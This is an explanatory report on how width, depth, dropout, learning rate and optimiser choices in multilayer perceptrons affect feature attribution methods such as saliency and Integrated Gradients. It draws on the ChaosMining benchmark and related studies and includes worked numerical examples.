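# How width, depth, dropout, optimiser and other training choices affect feature attributions

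## What a feature attribution is and when it counts as correct

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input, that measure how much each input contributed to one of a machine learning model's outputs. People use attributions to explain individual decisions, debug models and, in an explanation audit, judge which inputs drive a model's behaviour.

Suppose a bank trains a neural network to predict whether a borrower will default on a loan, using twenty numbers about each applicant. Only five of them, say income, existing debt, missed payments, loan size and loan term, bear on default. These five are the predictive features, and the other fifteen are irrelevant features. When the network rates an applicant as a bad risk, we might want the attribution to identify the inputs that bear on default, or the inputs the network responded to, even if some of those are irrelevant. The two mostly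 coincide if the network has learned the task well, which depends partly on how the bank built and trained it.

### The network and its settings

The simplest kind of neural network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which every unit receives the outputs of all the units in the previous layer. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The usual function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

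Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. The optimiser is the rule that turns the error into changes in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error on a small batch of examples. Adam, a common alternative, also scales each weight's step according to the recent gradients for that weight. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each step (40% of them at a dropout rate of 0.4) to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. All units are active after training. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at each step.

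A setting, or hyperparameter, is any such choice the developer makes before training. Two runs with identical settings can still produce different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. The seed is the number that fixes both.

### How attribution methods score an input

Write F(x) for the network's output, here the predicted risk of default, on an applicant with inputs x = (x₁, …, x₂₀). Saliency is the gradient of the output with respect to each input:

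Saliencyᵢ(x) = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient with respect to xᵢ measures how fast the output would change if xᵢ changed by a tiny amount. The method goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which used it to highlight the areas of a picture that mattered for a given class. Many users take the gradient's absolute value, which discards whether an input pushed the output up or down.

The rate at which a model's output changes with a feature is different from how much that feature contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so saliency ranks x₂ first. But if the investor puts 100,000 dollars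 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, x₁ contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, measures contributions relative to a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

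IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Averaging the gradients along the path also fixes a failure of saliency. For example, suppose a network with one input computes F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the saliency score is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients includes the nonzero gradients between 0 and 1 and returns a score of 1.

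Feature ablation replaces one input with its baseline value and records the change in output:

Ablationᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

Ablation is easy to interpret, but it removes inputs one at a time, which distorts the attributions when inputs work jointly. For example, if F returns the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero, then removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0. Ablation therefore credits each input with 1, and the total of 2 is twice the difference between the output and the baseline output. Integrated Gradients credits the smaller input with 1 and the larger with 0.

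*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and propagates the differences back through the network in a single pass.

All of these except saliency depend on the baseline. The user has to choose it carefully, according to *Captum* (2020), the paper on a software library for attributions. For example, an applicant with an average income can get a large income score if the baseline is zero income, but gets an income score of zero if the baseline is average income.

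### Feature recovery and fidelity

Feature recovery is how well attributions pick out the task's predictive features. A convenient measure is functional precision (FPrec), the share of the k predictive features that are among the k highest-scored inputs. If three of the bank's five predictive features are in the top five, FPrec is 0.6. A random ranking of the twenty inputs would average 0.25.

Fidelity is how well attributions describe what the trained model responds to, whether or not it learned the task. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define it in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* as capturing the model's true decision-making process, and they criticise papers for using such terms inconsistently. The inconsistency matters here because "ground truth" can mean either the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data or the features that influence the model's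 prediction. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They adopt the second meaning, under which a good explanation of a model that relies on a spurious correlation should report that correlation.

Which standard to prefer depends on the use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, which score an input by its average effect on the output as inputs are revealed in every possible order. One version credits only inputs that the model uses, and the other spreads credit to inputs correlated with them. In a model of loan default, where a rejected applicant would want to know how to lower their predicted risk, changing the features ranked highest by the model-only version lowered it much faster. In a simulation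 where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the version that spreads credit found more of the 40.

Chen and colleagues first fitted the gene model as a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. They then replaced it with an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared weights, much as weight decay does, and so spreads weight across the group. The model-only Shapley values recovered more of the true genes with the Elastic Net than with the Lasso. The attribution method was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from how they fitted the model. Both models were linear, so the result does not show that weight decay has the same effect in a neural network.

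### How a setting can change the scores

For example, suppose a network uses two inputs to predict whether an applicant will default. Existing debt, x₁, determines default, while the day of the month on which the applicant applied, x₂, is unrelated to it. One applicant has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 in rescaled units, and the baseline is zero for both inputs. The three networks below all output 1.1 for this applicant.

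| Network | F(x) | Saliency for debt, day | Ablation for debt, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly trained | 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| Relies on debt, flat above x₁ = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.1x₂ | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0.1 |
| Relies on debt, constant slope | 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂ | 0.5, 0.1 | 1, 0.1 |

Integrated Gradients agrees with ablation in every row because the inputs do not interact. For the badly trained network, ablation is exactly right about the model, since removing the day of the month lowers the output by 0.9. It passes the fidelity test but fails the recovery test, with an FPrec of zero. A better attribution method would not help, because any method that ranked debt first would misdescribe the network.

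Ablation gives identical scores for the two networks that rely on debt. Saliency ranks debt first for the network with a constant slope, but ranks the day of the month first for the network that has gone flat. Saliency's FPrec therefore drops from 1 to 0, although debt contributes equally to both networks' outputs. The gradient still correctly describes how a tiny change would affect the output, but it is a poor guide to what produced that output.

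A setting can therefore act through the model, by changing which inputs the network uses, or through the method, by changing the function's shape so that the same reliance gets a different score. It can also do both. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same output for every input, and pointed out that training can produce either network depending on the initialisation. Saliency and Integrated Gradients give two such networks the same scores because they depend only on the function.

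As a result, when an explanation does badly, the evaluator often cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) named this difficulty the blame problem.

### Why researchers construct the data

Nobody knows the right scores outside constructed tasks. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the right answer on real data "fundamentally ill-defined", because a trained network may rely on shortcuts that no one has thought of. Researchers therefore generate data from a formula or modify an existing dataset, so that they know which features matter. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified existing data in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

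This establishes what the task depends on, but not what the network depends on, even if the network is highly accurate. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. A network reached 100% accuracy on the training images while ignoring the objects in the centre. They conclude that a fair test of fidelity needs a network whose weights the researcher has set by hand. For someone studying recovery, this case is more a finding than a flaw, because a recovery score should detect that a network ignores half the planted features.

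Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, ran the same attribution methods on handcrafted and trained networks, which gives some idea of how much training adds to the error. In one task, the weight of a continuous input depended on a categorical input. The mean squared error of Integrated Gradients was zero on the handcrafted network and 0.084 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues expected such a gap, because imperfectly trained models may not match the intended answer. But where one input cancelled another, the error was higher on the handcrafted networks (0.175) than on the trained ones (0.060). They suspect that training spread the cancellation over many units, which left fewer zero gradients to block the signal. If so, training affected the error by changing how the method behaved. However, all their trained networks for these tasks had three hidden layers of 100 units, so the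 results can't be used to compare training recipes.

Most benchmarks with constructed data have this limit, for a sensible reason. Their purpose is to compare attribution methods, and a fair comparison holds the training recipe constant. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data from an additive formula with independent inputs:

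Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + βₚg(Xₚ) + ε

The function g sets the type of effect, each β sets its strength, and ε is random noise, so the true contribution of input j is g(xⱼ)βⱼ. In most of their tests, Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks per condition and correlated the attributions with these true contributions on 1,000 test cases. Plain gradients did badly. Another test was closer to the bank's problem, with ten of the twenty inputs mattering. For each case, they counted how many of the ten inputs with the largest absolute scores were among the ten that mattered, which amounts to FPrec. Gradients were nearly perfect on this test for linear effects and categorical inputs, so a method can evidently measure contributions poorly and still recover the features that matter.

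Koenen and Wright varied the type and strength of the effects, the preprocessing of the inputs and, in the recovery test, the amount of training data. They did not vary the training settings. Every network used dropout of 0.4 and Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.01, so the study cannot show whether gradients would do as well without dropout. The layers had 256, 128 and 64 units for continuous inputs and half as many for categorical ones, so the study cannot separate any effect of width from that of data type.

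Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, goes further in holding the network constant. The paper proposes a method that filters each gradient through a matrix built from the gradients of the whole training set, and compares it with four established methods. The tasks have twenty inputs, of which five are informative (six in a task built on interactions). Katakam trained one network per task and seed, with four hidden layers, Adam and no dropout, and applied every method to the same saved network. On the linear task, the share of the five top-ranked inputs that were informative ranged from 0.643 for the gradient times the input to 0.915 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case. Because the networks were the same, the methods account for the whole difference. The variation across the four seeds is harder to interpret, because each seed produced a new dataset as well as a new network.

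Katakam also scored only the cases that the network classified correctly, about 921 of 1,000 on the linear task, because a network that gets a case wrong may have used different features. This makes sense for testing attribution methods, but it removes many of the cases in which the effects of bad training would be most likely to show.

The ChaosMining experiments on MLPs isolate the effect of training by reversing this design. They keep the data and the attribution method fixed, change one setting, retrain, and check whether FPrec changes. Scoring the same networks with several methods helps somewhat to tell whether the network or the attribution method is responsible for a drop. If every method stops identifying the predictive features, the network has probably stopped using them. If only saliency does, the function has more likely become flat around the inputs being explained.

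## Changing one setting at a time: the ChaosMining experiments on multilayer perceptrons

Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *ChaosMining*, trained MLPs on tasks with a few predictive features and 100 irrelevant ones. For each change to their default training recipe, they recorded how well the networks predicted and how well four attribution methods picked out the predictive features.

### The fifteen tasks

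Each task is a formula that turns between one and ten predictive features into a target number. Six of the fifteen formulas use a single feature, and the other nine use two to ten. Some examples:

| Predictive features | Target |
|---|---|
| 1 | a² |
| 1 | sin(a) |
| 3 | 0.5a³ + 0.75b² + ac |
| 5 | 0.5(a − b)² + 0.2(c + de)³ − 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.5(b − c)²/(a² + 1) + tan(d)·log(e² + 1) + 0.5cos(f)·sin(g) |
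| 8 | a + b²/2 + c³/3 + d⁴/4 + e⁵/5 + f⁶/6 + f⁷/7 + g⁸/8 |

The network receives both the predictive and irrelevant features and must learn from the examples which ones matter. All the inputs are independent, so no irrelevant input can serve as a proxy for a predictive one. The formulas give the correct predictions, and their exact derivatives let Shi and colleagues compute the correct attribution scores too.

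The predictive features within a formula can differ greatly in importance. In the eight-feature formula, the feature a can move the target by up to 1 in either direction if the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The term g⁸/8 adds at most 0.125, and at g = 0.5 it adds only 0.0005. The training targets also contain noise of 0.01, so learning about g barely improves a network's predictions on most examples. FPrec still counts g as one of the eight features to find.

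That formula also contains only seven different letters, with f appearing twice. This may be a misprint. If the data follow the formula as printed, the eighth "predictive" feature has no effect on the target, and a network that learned the task perfectly would usually get an FPrec of 7/8, or 0.875.

The descriptions of the inputs conflict too. The paper's main text gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its appendix gives a variance of 0.33 and states that every value is then clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The dataset card on Hugging Face gives a variance of 1 and states that the values are normalised. Readers can't check these descriptions against the released dataset, because it contains the fifteen formulas but not the sampled inputs.

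Whether the inputs are clipped hardly matters for a formula like sin(a), but it matters a lot for tangents and high powers. The tangent grows without limit as its input approaches 1.57, and about 12% of values from a normal distribution with variance 1 are larger than that in size. With clipping, the tangent never exceeds 1.56. Without it, an input of 3 would make g⁸/8 equal to 820. Because training minimised the squared error, a few samples like that would dominate the total error and make the learning task very different. The calculations below use the appendix's version, which is the most detailed.

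### The default recipe and the two scores

The default recipe uses 8,000 samples for training and 2,000 for testing. The network has width 100 and depth 3, and is trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, without dropout, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Shi and colleagues repeated each experiment with five seeds, so testing one value of one setting on every formula means training 75 networks.

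The ChaosMining experiments applied saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation to the trained networks, and approximated the integral in Integrated Gradients with ten steps. The baseline was zero for every input, which is also each input's average value.

One score, FPrec, is the share of the k predictive features that rank in the top k. Under a random ranking, each predictive feature has a k/(k + 100) chance of ranking there, so the expected FPrec is also k/(k + 100). This is about 0.01 for one predictive feature, 0.05 for five and 0.09 for ten, and it averages about 0.04 over the fifteen formulas.

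FPrec on a single case can only be 0 or 1 when the formula has one predictive feature. These formulas make up 40% of the benchmark, so an average that weights all fifteen formulas equally depends heavily on whether a method can find one input among 101.

The other score, UScore, measures how close an estimate ŷ is to the true value y:

UScore = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / (|ŷᵢ| + |yᵢ| + ε)]

N is the number of cases and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Shi and colleagues chose UScore over the mean absolute error because the formulas produce targets on different scales, and UScore always lies between 0 and 1.

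For example, a prediction of 0.8 for a true value of 1 scores 1 − 0.2/1.8, or 0.89. A prediction of 0.3 for a true value of 0.1 is off by the same amount but scores only 0.5. Any prediction with the wrong sign scores roughly zero, even one as close as 0.005 for a true value of −0.005. The score therefore penalises small errors heavily on a target like sin(a), which often passes close to zero. The networks were trained to minimise squared error, which such small misses barely increase.

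### What each change did

The table gives the direction in which each change improved prediction.

| Setting | Default | What improved prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features | 100 | Fewer |
| Samples | 10,000 | More |
| Label noise | 0.01 | Less |
| Width | 100 | Narrower layers |
| Depth | 3 | More layers |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | Higher |
| Dropout | None | More |
| Optimiser | Adam | No ranking given, but ASGD failed |

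Attribution quality mostly rose and fell with prediction quality. Feature ablation was an exception in the dropout sweep.

Shi and colleagues report these results in plots and text, without a table of values, so the directions of the effects are clearer than their sizes. The trends also can't continue indefinitely, because a dropout rate close to 1 would leave almost no active units to learn with, and a high enough learning rate makes training diverge. The dropout finding is therefore that more dropout helped over some range above zero, for networks otherwise like the default one.

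The result for irrelevant features needs an adjustment, because removing them also raises the FPrec that random guessing would get. With five predictive features, that figure rises from 0.05 with 100 irrelevant features to 0.33 with ten. Some of any rise in FPrec in that sweep would therefore occur even if the networks and attributions were no better, though the prediction score doesn't have this problem.

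Most of the other results seem consistent with the default network overfitting, meaning that it learns accidental patterns in its training examples. If a depth of 3 means three hidden layers, the network has about 30,500 weights for a one-feature task, but only 8,000 training examples. It trains on those examples 1,000 times. More data, less label noise, fewer irrelevant inputs and more dropout all tend to reduce overfitting, and all of them helped. Overfitting is a less natural explanation for the benefits of depth and a higher learning rate.

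### Why wider networks did worse

Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons in a wide layer may memorise the irrelevant features, and chance correlations among them, instead of learning the real pattern. They did not test this explanation separately.

The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because deeper networks also have more weights and did better. Doubling the width from 100 to 200 doubles the number of weights attached to the irrelevant inputs, from 10,000 to 20,000, while adding another layer leaves that number unchanged. This difference is consistent with the authors' guess. Widening only the later layers would help to test it, since the first layer would then have no additional neurons to pick up irrelevant inputs.

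*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) makes a similar suggestion about networks that combine several kinds of molecular data. In its experiments, large numbers of noise features could distort the ranking of otherwise strongly predictive features. The authors speculate that a smaller network is less able to exploit noise features, which would make its attributions more consistent between training runs. But resizing the layers to match the amount of noise gave inconsistent results, so this is weak evidence that narrower networks are a dependable remedy.

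Long training may also explain why the wide networks did worse. A wide network may learn the real pattern sooner than a narrow one and then spend more of its 1,000 epochs fitting noise. Koenen and Wright, by comparison, trained for at most 300 epochs and stopped after 50 epochs without improvement on held-out data. If Shi and colleagues had kept the version of each network from its best epoch, the wide ones might have done as well as the narrow ones. The width effect would then be a result of training for too long, and developers who stop early would have little reason to worry about it. Dropout might also help less with early stopping, because there would be less overfitting to correct.

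The first author's dissertation, *Advances in Explainable AI for Deep Learning* (Shi, 2024), also tracked FPrec over 300 epochs of training. All four attribution methods improved at similar rates. The default recipe trains for 1,000 epochs, so this comparison can't show whether attributions get worse late in training, or whether they do so sooner in wide networks.

### Why ASGD failed

Averaged stochastic gradient descent (ASGD) takes ordinary gradient steps and averages the weights over many of them, which should reduce any oscillation around a good solution. In ChaosMining, ASGD was notably bad at learning the weights. Shi and colleagues say this is "potentially" due to oscillating gradients. Shi's dissertation omits "potentially", but neither text supports the explanation with a measurement.

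The optimiser's default values suggest a different explanation. Shi and colleagues tested optimisers from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, with their default settings. According to the documentation, PyTorch's *ASGD* starts averaging at step 1,000,000 by default. With 8,000 training examples, 1,000 epochs reach a million steps only if each step uses eight examples or fewer. The paper doesn't give the batch size for the MLPs. At 128 examples per step, the batch size used for images, training would end after about 63,000 steps, before averaging began.

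So ASGD probably never started averaging, which would mean Shi and colleagues tested something close to plain stochastic gradient descent. PyTorch's default learning rate for ASGD is 0.01, ten times the rate in the ChaosMining recipe. If every optimiser ran at the recipe's 0.001, ASGD may have moved too slowly to learn the task before training ended. The same learning rate also leads to different step sizes in Adam, which rescales the step for each weight.

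The training error would show which explanation is right. If it jumps around, the optimiser is oscillating and usually needs a lower learning rate, whereas a slow, steady fall usually means the rate should be higher. Until someone checks, the result is a warning about untuned ASGD but little evidence of how the choice of optimiser affects attributions, because a network that has learned almost nothing will get a poor FPrec with any optimiser.

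### Why saliency found the right features more often

Saliency had the highest FPrec of the four methods throughout the MLP experiments. In the appendix, Shi and colleagues also compared three of the methods with their own true attribution scores, calculated from the formulas. Integrated Gradients came closest to its true values, followed by feature ablation. Saliency was the least accurate of the three, even though it was the best at finding the predictive features.

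An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the target is a², and a network has learned

F(a, b) = a² + 0.05b

where b is irrelevant. The network has learned the task almost correctly but also relies slightly on b. Consider a case with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8.

The gradient with respect to a is 2a, which is 0.20, and the gradient with respect to b is 0.05. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each input's average gradient along the path by the input's change from the baseline. This gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for b. Ablation gives the same two scores, because setting a to zero lowers the output by 0.01 and setting b to zero lowers it by 0.04.

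| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Ranked first | FPrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.20 | 0.05 | a | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | b | 0 |
| Feature ablation | 0.01 | 0.04 | b | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and ablation describe this network correctly, since b contributes 0.04 of its 0.05 output. They fail at feature recovery because a is close to the baseline in this example and so contributes little, while b is far from it. Saliency does better here because it doesn't measure distance from the baseline, and the network responds more strongly to a small change in a than to the same change in b.

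This will happen often in ChaosMining, because the baseline is the average input and many values of a lie near it. With b fixed at 0.8, Integrated Gradients wrongly ranks b first whenever a is between −0.2 and 0.2, which is about 27% of cases under the appendix's input distribution. Saliency does so only when a is between −0.025 and 0.025, or about 3.5% of cases.

The gap widens with more irrelevant inputs. Suppose there are 100 of them and the network gives each a weight of 0.05. About 8% of values sit at −1 or 1 after clipping, so in almost every case at least one irrelevant input is at the maximum distance from the baseline and gets an Integrated Gradients score of 0.05 in size. The relevant input scores higher only if a² exceeds 0.05, and in about 30% of cases it doesn't. Saliency's error rate stays at 3.5%, because an irrelevant input's gradient is the same at any distance from the baseline.

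This explanation assumes that we rank the inputs separately for each case. If we instead average the size of the Integrated Gradients scores over many cases, a gets about 0.28 and each irrelevant input about 0.02, so a ranks first. Someone who wants to know which inputs a model uses overall can therefore avoid most of the problem without switching to saliency.

In line with this, Shi reports that saliency was the most consistent method, meaning that its top features for a single case agreed best with the average importance over the whole dataset. This is agreement across cases for one network, whereas this report uses "explanation consistency" to mean agreement across separately trained networks. Saliency also took the least compute, while Integrated Gradients needed considerably more time and memory.

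The ChaosMining formulas also suit saliency. Saliency fails on plateaus, and none of the six single-feature formulas has one. The formulas a, sin(a) and exp(a) − 1.5 are never flat between −1 and 1. The other three are flat only at the baseline, a = 0, where a contributes nothing. A benchmark with plateaus in its formulas could reverse the ranking of the methods.

### Why Integrated Gradients matched the true values better

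Training reduces the error in a network's output but doesn't directly constrain its slope. For example, if a network learns a² + 0.02·sin(10a) instead of a², its output is never off by more than 0.02, but its slope can be off by as much as 0.2. ReLU networks are especially prone to this because their output consists of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet.

Integrated Gradients averages over such errors in the slope. With a single input, its score equals the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline, so it is off by no more than 0.02 in this example. At a = 0.5, where the true value is 0.25, an error of 0.02 gives a UScore of about 0.96, whereas a slope estimate of 0.8 for a true slope of 1 gives 0.89. Ablation also compares two outputs, so it has the same advantage.

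An error of 0.2 in a slope of 1 usually won't affect the ranking if the irrelevant inputs have much smaller slopes. That is why saliency can estimate the true derivatives inaccurately and still have the best FPrec.

Shi and colleagues don't state whether these UScores include the irrelevant inputs. The true attribution of an irrelevant input is zero under all three methods, and UScore gives almost nothing for any nonzero estimate of a true zero, so an estimate of 0.0004 does no better than one of 0.04. If the irrelevant inputs were included, a method that was perfect on every predictive feature would still average at most about k/(k + 100), which is below 0.1 for every formula. If they were excluded, UScore doesn't measure how much credit a method assigns to irrelevant inputs. In both cases, the ranking of the methods by UScore depends almost entirely on the predictive features.

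### How closely attributions follow predictions

Shi and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of an attribution method depends closely on how well the model predicts. In their data there is a simple reason for this. Suppose a network has learned the right formula f and also gives a weight wⱼ to each irrelevant input bⱼ:

F(x) = f(x) + Σⱼ wⱼbⱼ

Because the irrelevant inputs are independent and have mean zero, the expected squared error on new data is Σⱼ wⱼ² Var(bⱼ), so any reliance on an irrelevant input makes the network's predictions worse. A change in training that removes this reliance will therefore tend to improve both the predictions and the FPrec.

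If an irrelevant input in real data is correlated with a predictive one, a network can use the irrelevant input and still predict well, so accuracy is weaker evidence that the network relies on the right inputs. In the bank's case, an applicant's postcode might predict default only because it is correlated with income. ChaosMining excludes such cases by construction.

Even with independent inputs, a network can predict badly and still get a high FPrec. In the example above with 100 irrelevant inputs at a weight of 0.05, the irrelevant inputs add an error with a variance of 0.07. The target a² has a variance of only 0.10, so the network predicts badly. Saliency still ranks a first in more than 96% of cases, because no single irrelevant input has a large slope. FPrec depends on which inputs rank at the top and is insensitive to many small errors further down.

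In the dropout sweep, feature ablation did not follow the trend of the other methods, which improved along with the predictions. Their improvement suggests that the networks were relying more on the predictive features. If so, ablation probably differed because of how it measures these networks, and a developer who used only ablation might draw the wrong conclusion about dropout.

ChaosMining's image experiments give some numbers on how far the link extends. Each image shows an object from one of ten classes on a much larger background of random noise or flowers. Shi and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around the highest-scored pixels, then divided the area it shared with the object's true rectangle by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. The table compares two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 (18 layers) and ResNet-50 (50 layers), on images with the object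 in the centre, using figures from Shi's dissertation.

| Background | Network | Accuracy | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | ResNet-18 | 77.4% | 0.678 | 0.530 | 0.551 | 0.677 |
| Noise | ResNet-50 | 83.2% | 0.656 | 0.326 | 0.457 | 0.682 |
| Flowers | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 0.745 | 0.610 | 0.618 | 0.825 |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 87.7% | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.863 |

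On flower backgrounds, the deeper network predicted better and all four methods located the object better. On noise backgrounds it also predicted better, but DeepLIFT got much worse, with a drop of 0.204 that is far larger than the reported spreads of 0.033 and 0.014. Integrated Gradients fell too, but its spread for ResNet-50 was 0.153, so that drop may be due to chance. The two networks differ in more than depth, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. It shows that a particular method can give worse attributions for a more accurate network.

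The link is clearest for networks that did no better than chance. Two older architectures, AlexNet and VGG13, never exceeded 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes, and none of the four methods scored above 0.023 on either network.

Shi and colleagues also used the link between prediction accuracy and attribution reliability to select inputs. Their method trains a network, discards the half of the inputs with the lowest attributions, and trains again on the rest. Since networks predict better with fewer irrelevant inputs, each round should make the next round's attributions more reliable. They compared this with the usual version, which ranks inputs using simpler models such as a linear model or a decision tree. On the five formulas with the most predictive features, the neural network version had lower prediction error and higher FPrec, but took much longer to run. The first network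 still has to be reasonably well trained, because a predictive feature that gets a low score in an early round is permanently discarded.

### Settings in combination

Changing one setting at a time makes it easy to see what caused a difference, and it takes less computation. If each of the eight factors had three values, a one-at-a-time design would need 17 recipes, or 1,275 networks across all formulas and seeds. Testing every combination would need 6,561 recipes, or about 492,000 networks.

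Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs, but each result holds only for the default values of the other settings. For example, Shi and colleagues varied the width without dropout. If wide networks do worse because they overfit, dropout might remove the disadvantage, and a developer who uses dropout could choose a wide network without harming the attributions. The width sweep doesn't test this, and neither does the dropout sweep, which kept the width at 100.

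The learning rate raises a similar problem. Raising it above the default of 0.001 improved the default network's predictions. The best learning rate may also change with depth, width and optimiser, so a network that did worse after one of these changed may only have needed a different learning rate. A fair comparison of two optimisers would tune the learning rate separately for each.

Changing one setting can reverse the effect of another. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that, in its MLP experiments, the effect of dropout on which features dominated a network's internal representation depended on the optimiser, and width had little effect.

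## Why width, depth, dropout and optimiser could change which inputs a network uses

The ChaosMining sweeps show which changes helped, but not why. Each setting has a candidate mechanism that could affect how much weight a trained network leaves on irrelevant inputs. Some of these mechanisms would produce effects in the same direction as the sweep results but look too weak to explain them, and the one for depth would produce the opposite effect to the one observed.

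### Why MLPs struggle to ignore irrelevant inputs

Suppose the bank replaced each applicant's income and debt with (income + debt)/√2 and (income − debt)/√2, and mixed the other inputs in a similar way. This is a rotation of the data. It keeps all the information, but the columns no longer mean anything individually. A training procedure is rotation invariant if rotating the training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged:

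ŷ(Ux | XUᵀ, y) = ŷ(x | X, y)

Here X holds the training inputs, y the training targets and U the rotation.

Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* why an MLP trained by plain gradient descent is rotation invariant. A first-layer unit receives the inputs only through the weighted sum w·x, and each example changes w by a multiple of x. Rotating the inputs therefore rotates the updates in the same way. If the starting weights come from a distribution that favours no direction, the weighted sums behave as before and nothing changes in the later layers.

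This is a disadvantage when few inputs matter. In the original data the network could ignore fifteen of the bank's twenty inputs, but in the rotated data every column carries some signal. A procedure that does equally well on both can't be taking advantage of the useless columns in the original data. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of examples such a procedure needs grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs.

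*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) tested whether this matters on real tables. Adding uninformative columns widened the gap between MLP-like networks and tree-based models, and removing them narrowed it. Randomly rotating the data put the neural networks ahead of the trees. The accuracy of the most MLP-like network barely changed, while the trees lost the advantage of having meaningful columns. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced a transformer for small tables, also reports that uninformative features hurt MLPs but barely affected a tree-based method.

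Ng's result left open whether plenty of data would solve the problem. For a linear target without noise it does, because linear regression finds the one predictive input exactly once it has as many independent examples as inputs. Warmuth and colleagues showed that label noise changes this. Suppose the target is one of d inputs plus noise of variance σ², the inputs have variance 1, and there are n examples. The expected squared error of any rotation-invariant procedure, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at least

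(d − 1)σ² / (n + dσ²)

Simple procedures that aren't rotation invariant can reduce this to roughly σ² log d / n. One of them replaces each weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ and trains both factors by gradient descent. The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ and vice versa, so large weights grow faster than small ones. As a result, a weight on a predictive input grows larger than the others.

The bank's data has this kind of noise even if the risk of default depends exactly on five inputs, because an applicant with a 20% risk either defaults or doesn't. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* that these yes-or-no labels are enough to cause the problem. The excess risk of a rotation-invariant procedure is at least of order (d − 1)/n, compared with s log d / n for the product version, where s is the number of predictive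 inputs. Ignoring constant factors, the numerators are 19 and 15 for the bank, which are close. With five predictive inputs out of 105, as in ChaosMining, they are 104 and 23.

Warmuth and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, then added as many noise pixels as there were real ones. Accuracy fell from 85% to 71% with an ordinary first layer and stayed at 85% with the product version. In the ordinary network, the weights on the noise pixels were almost as large as those on the image pixels.

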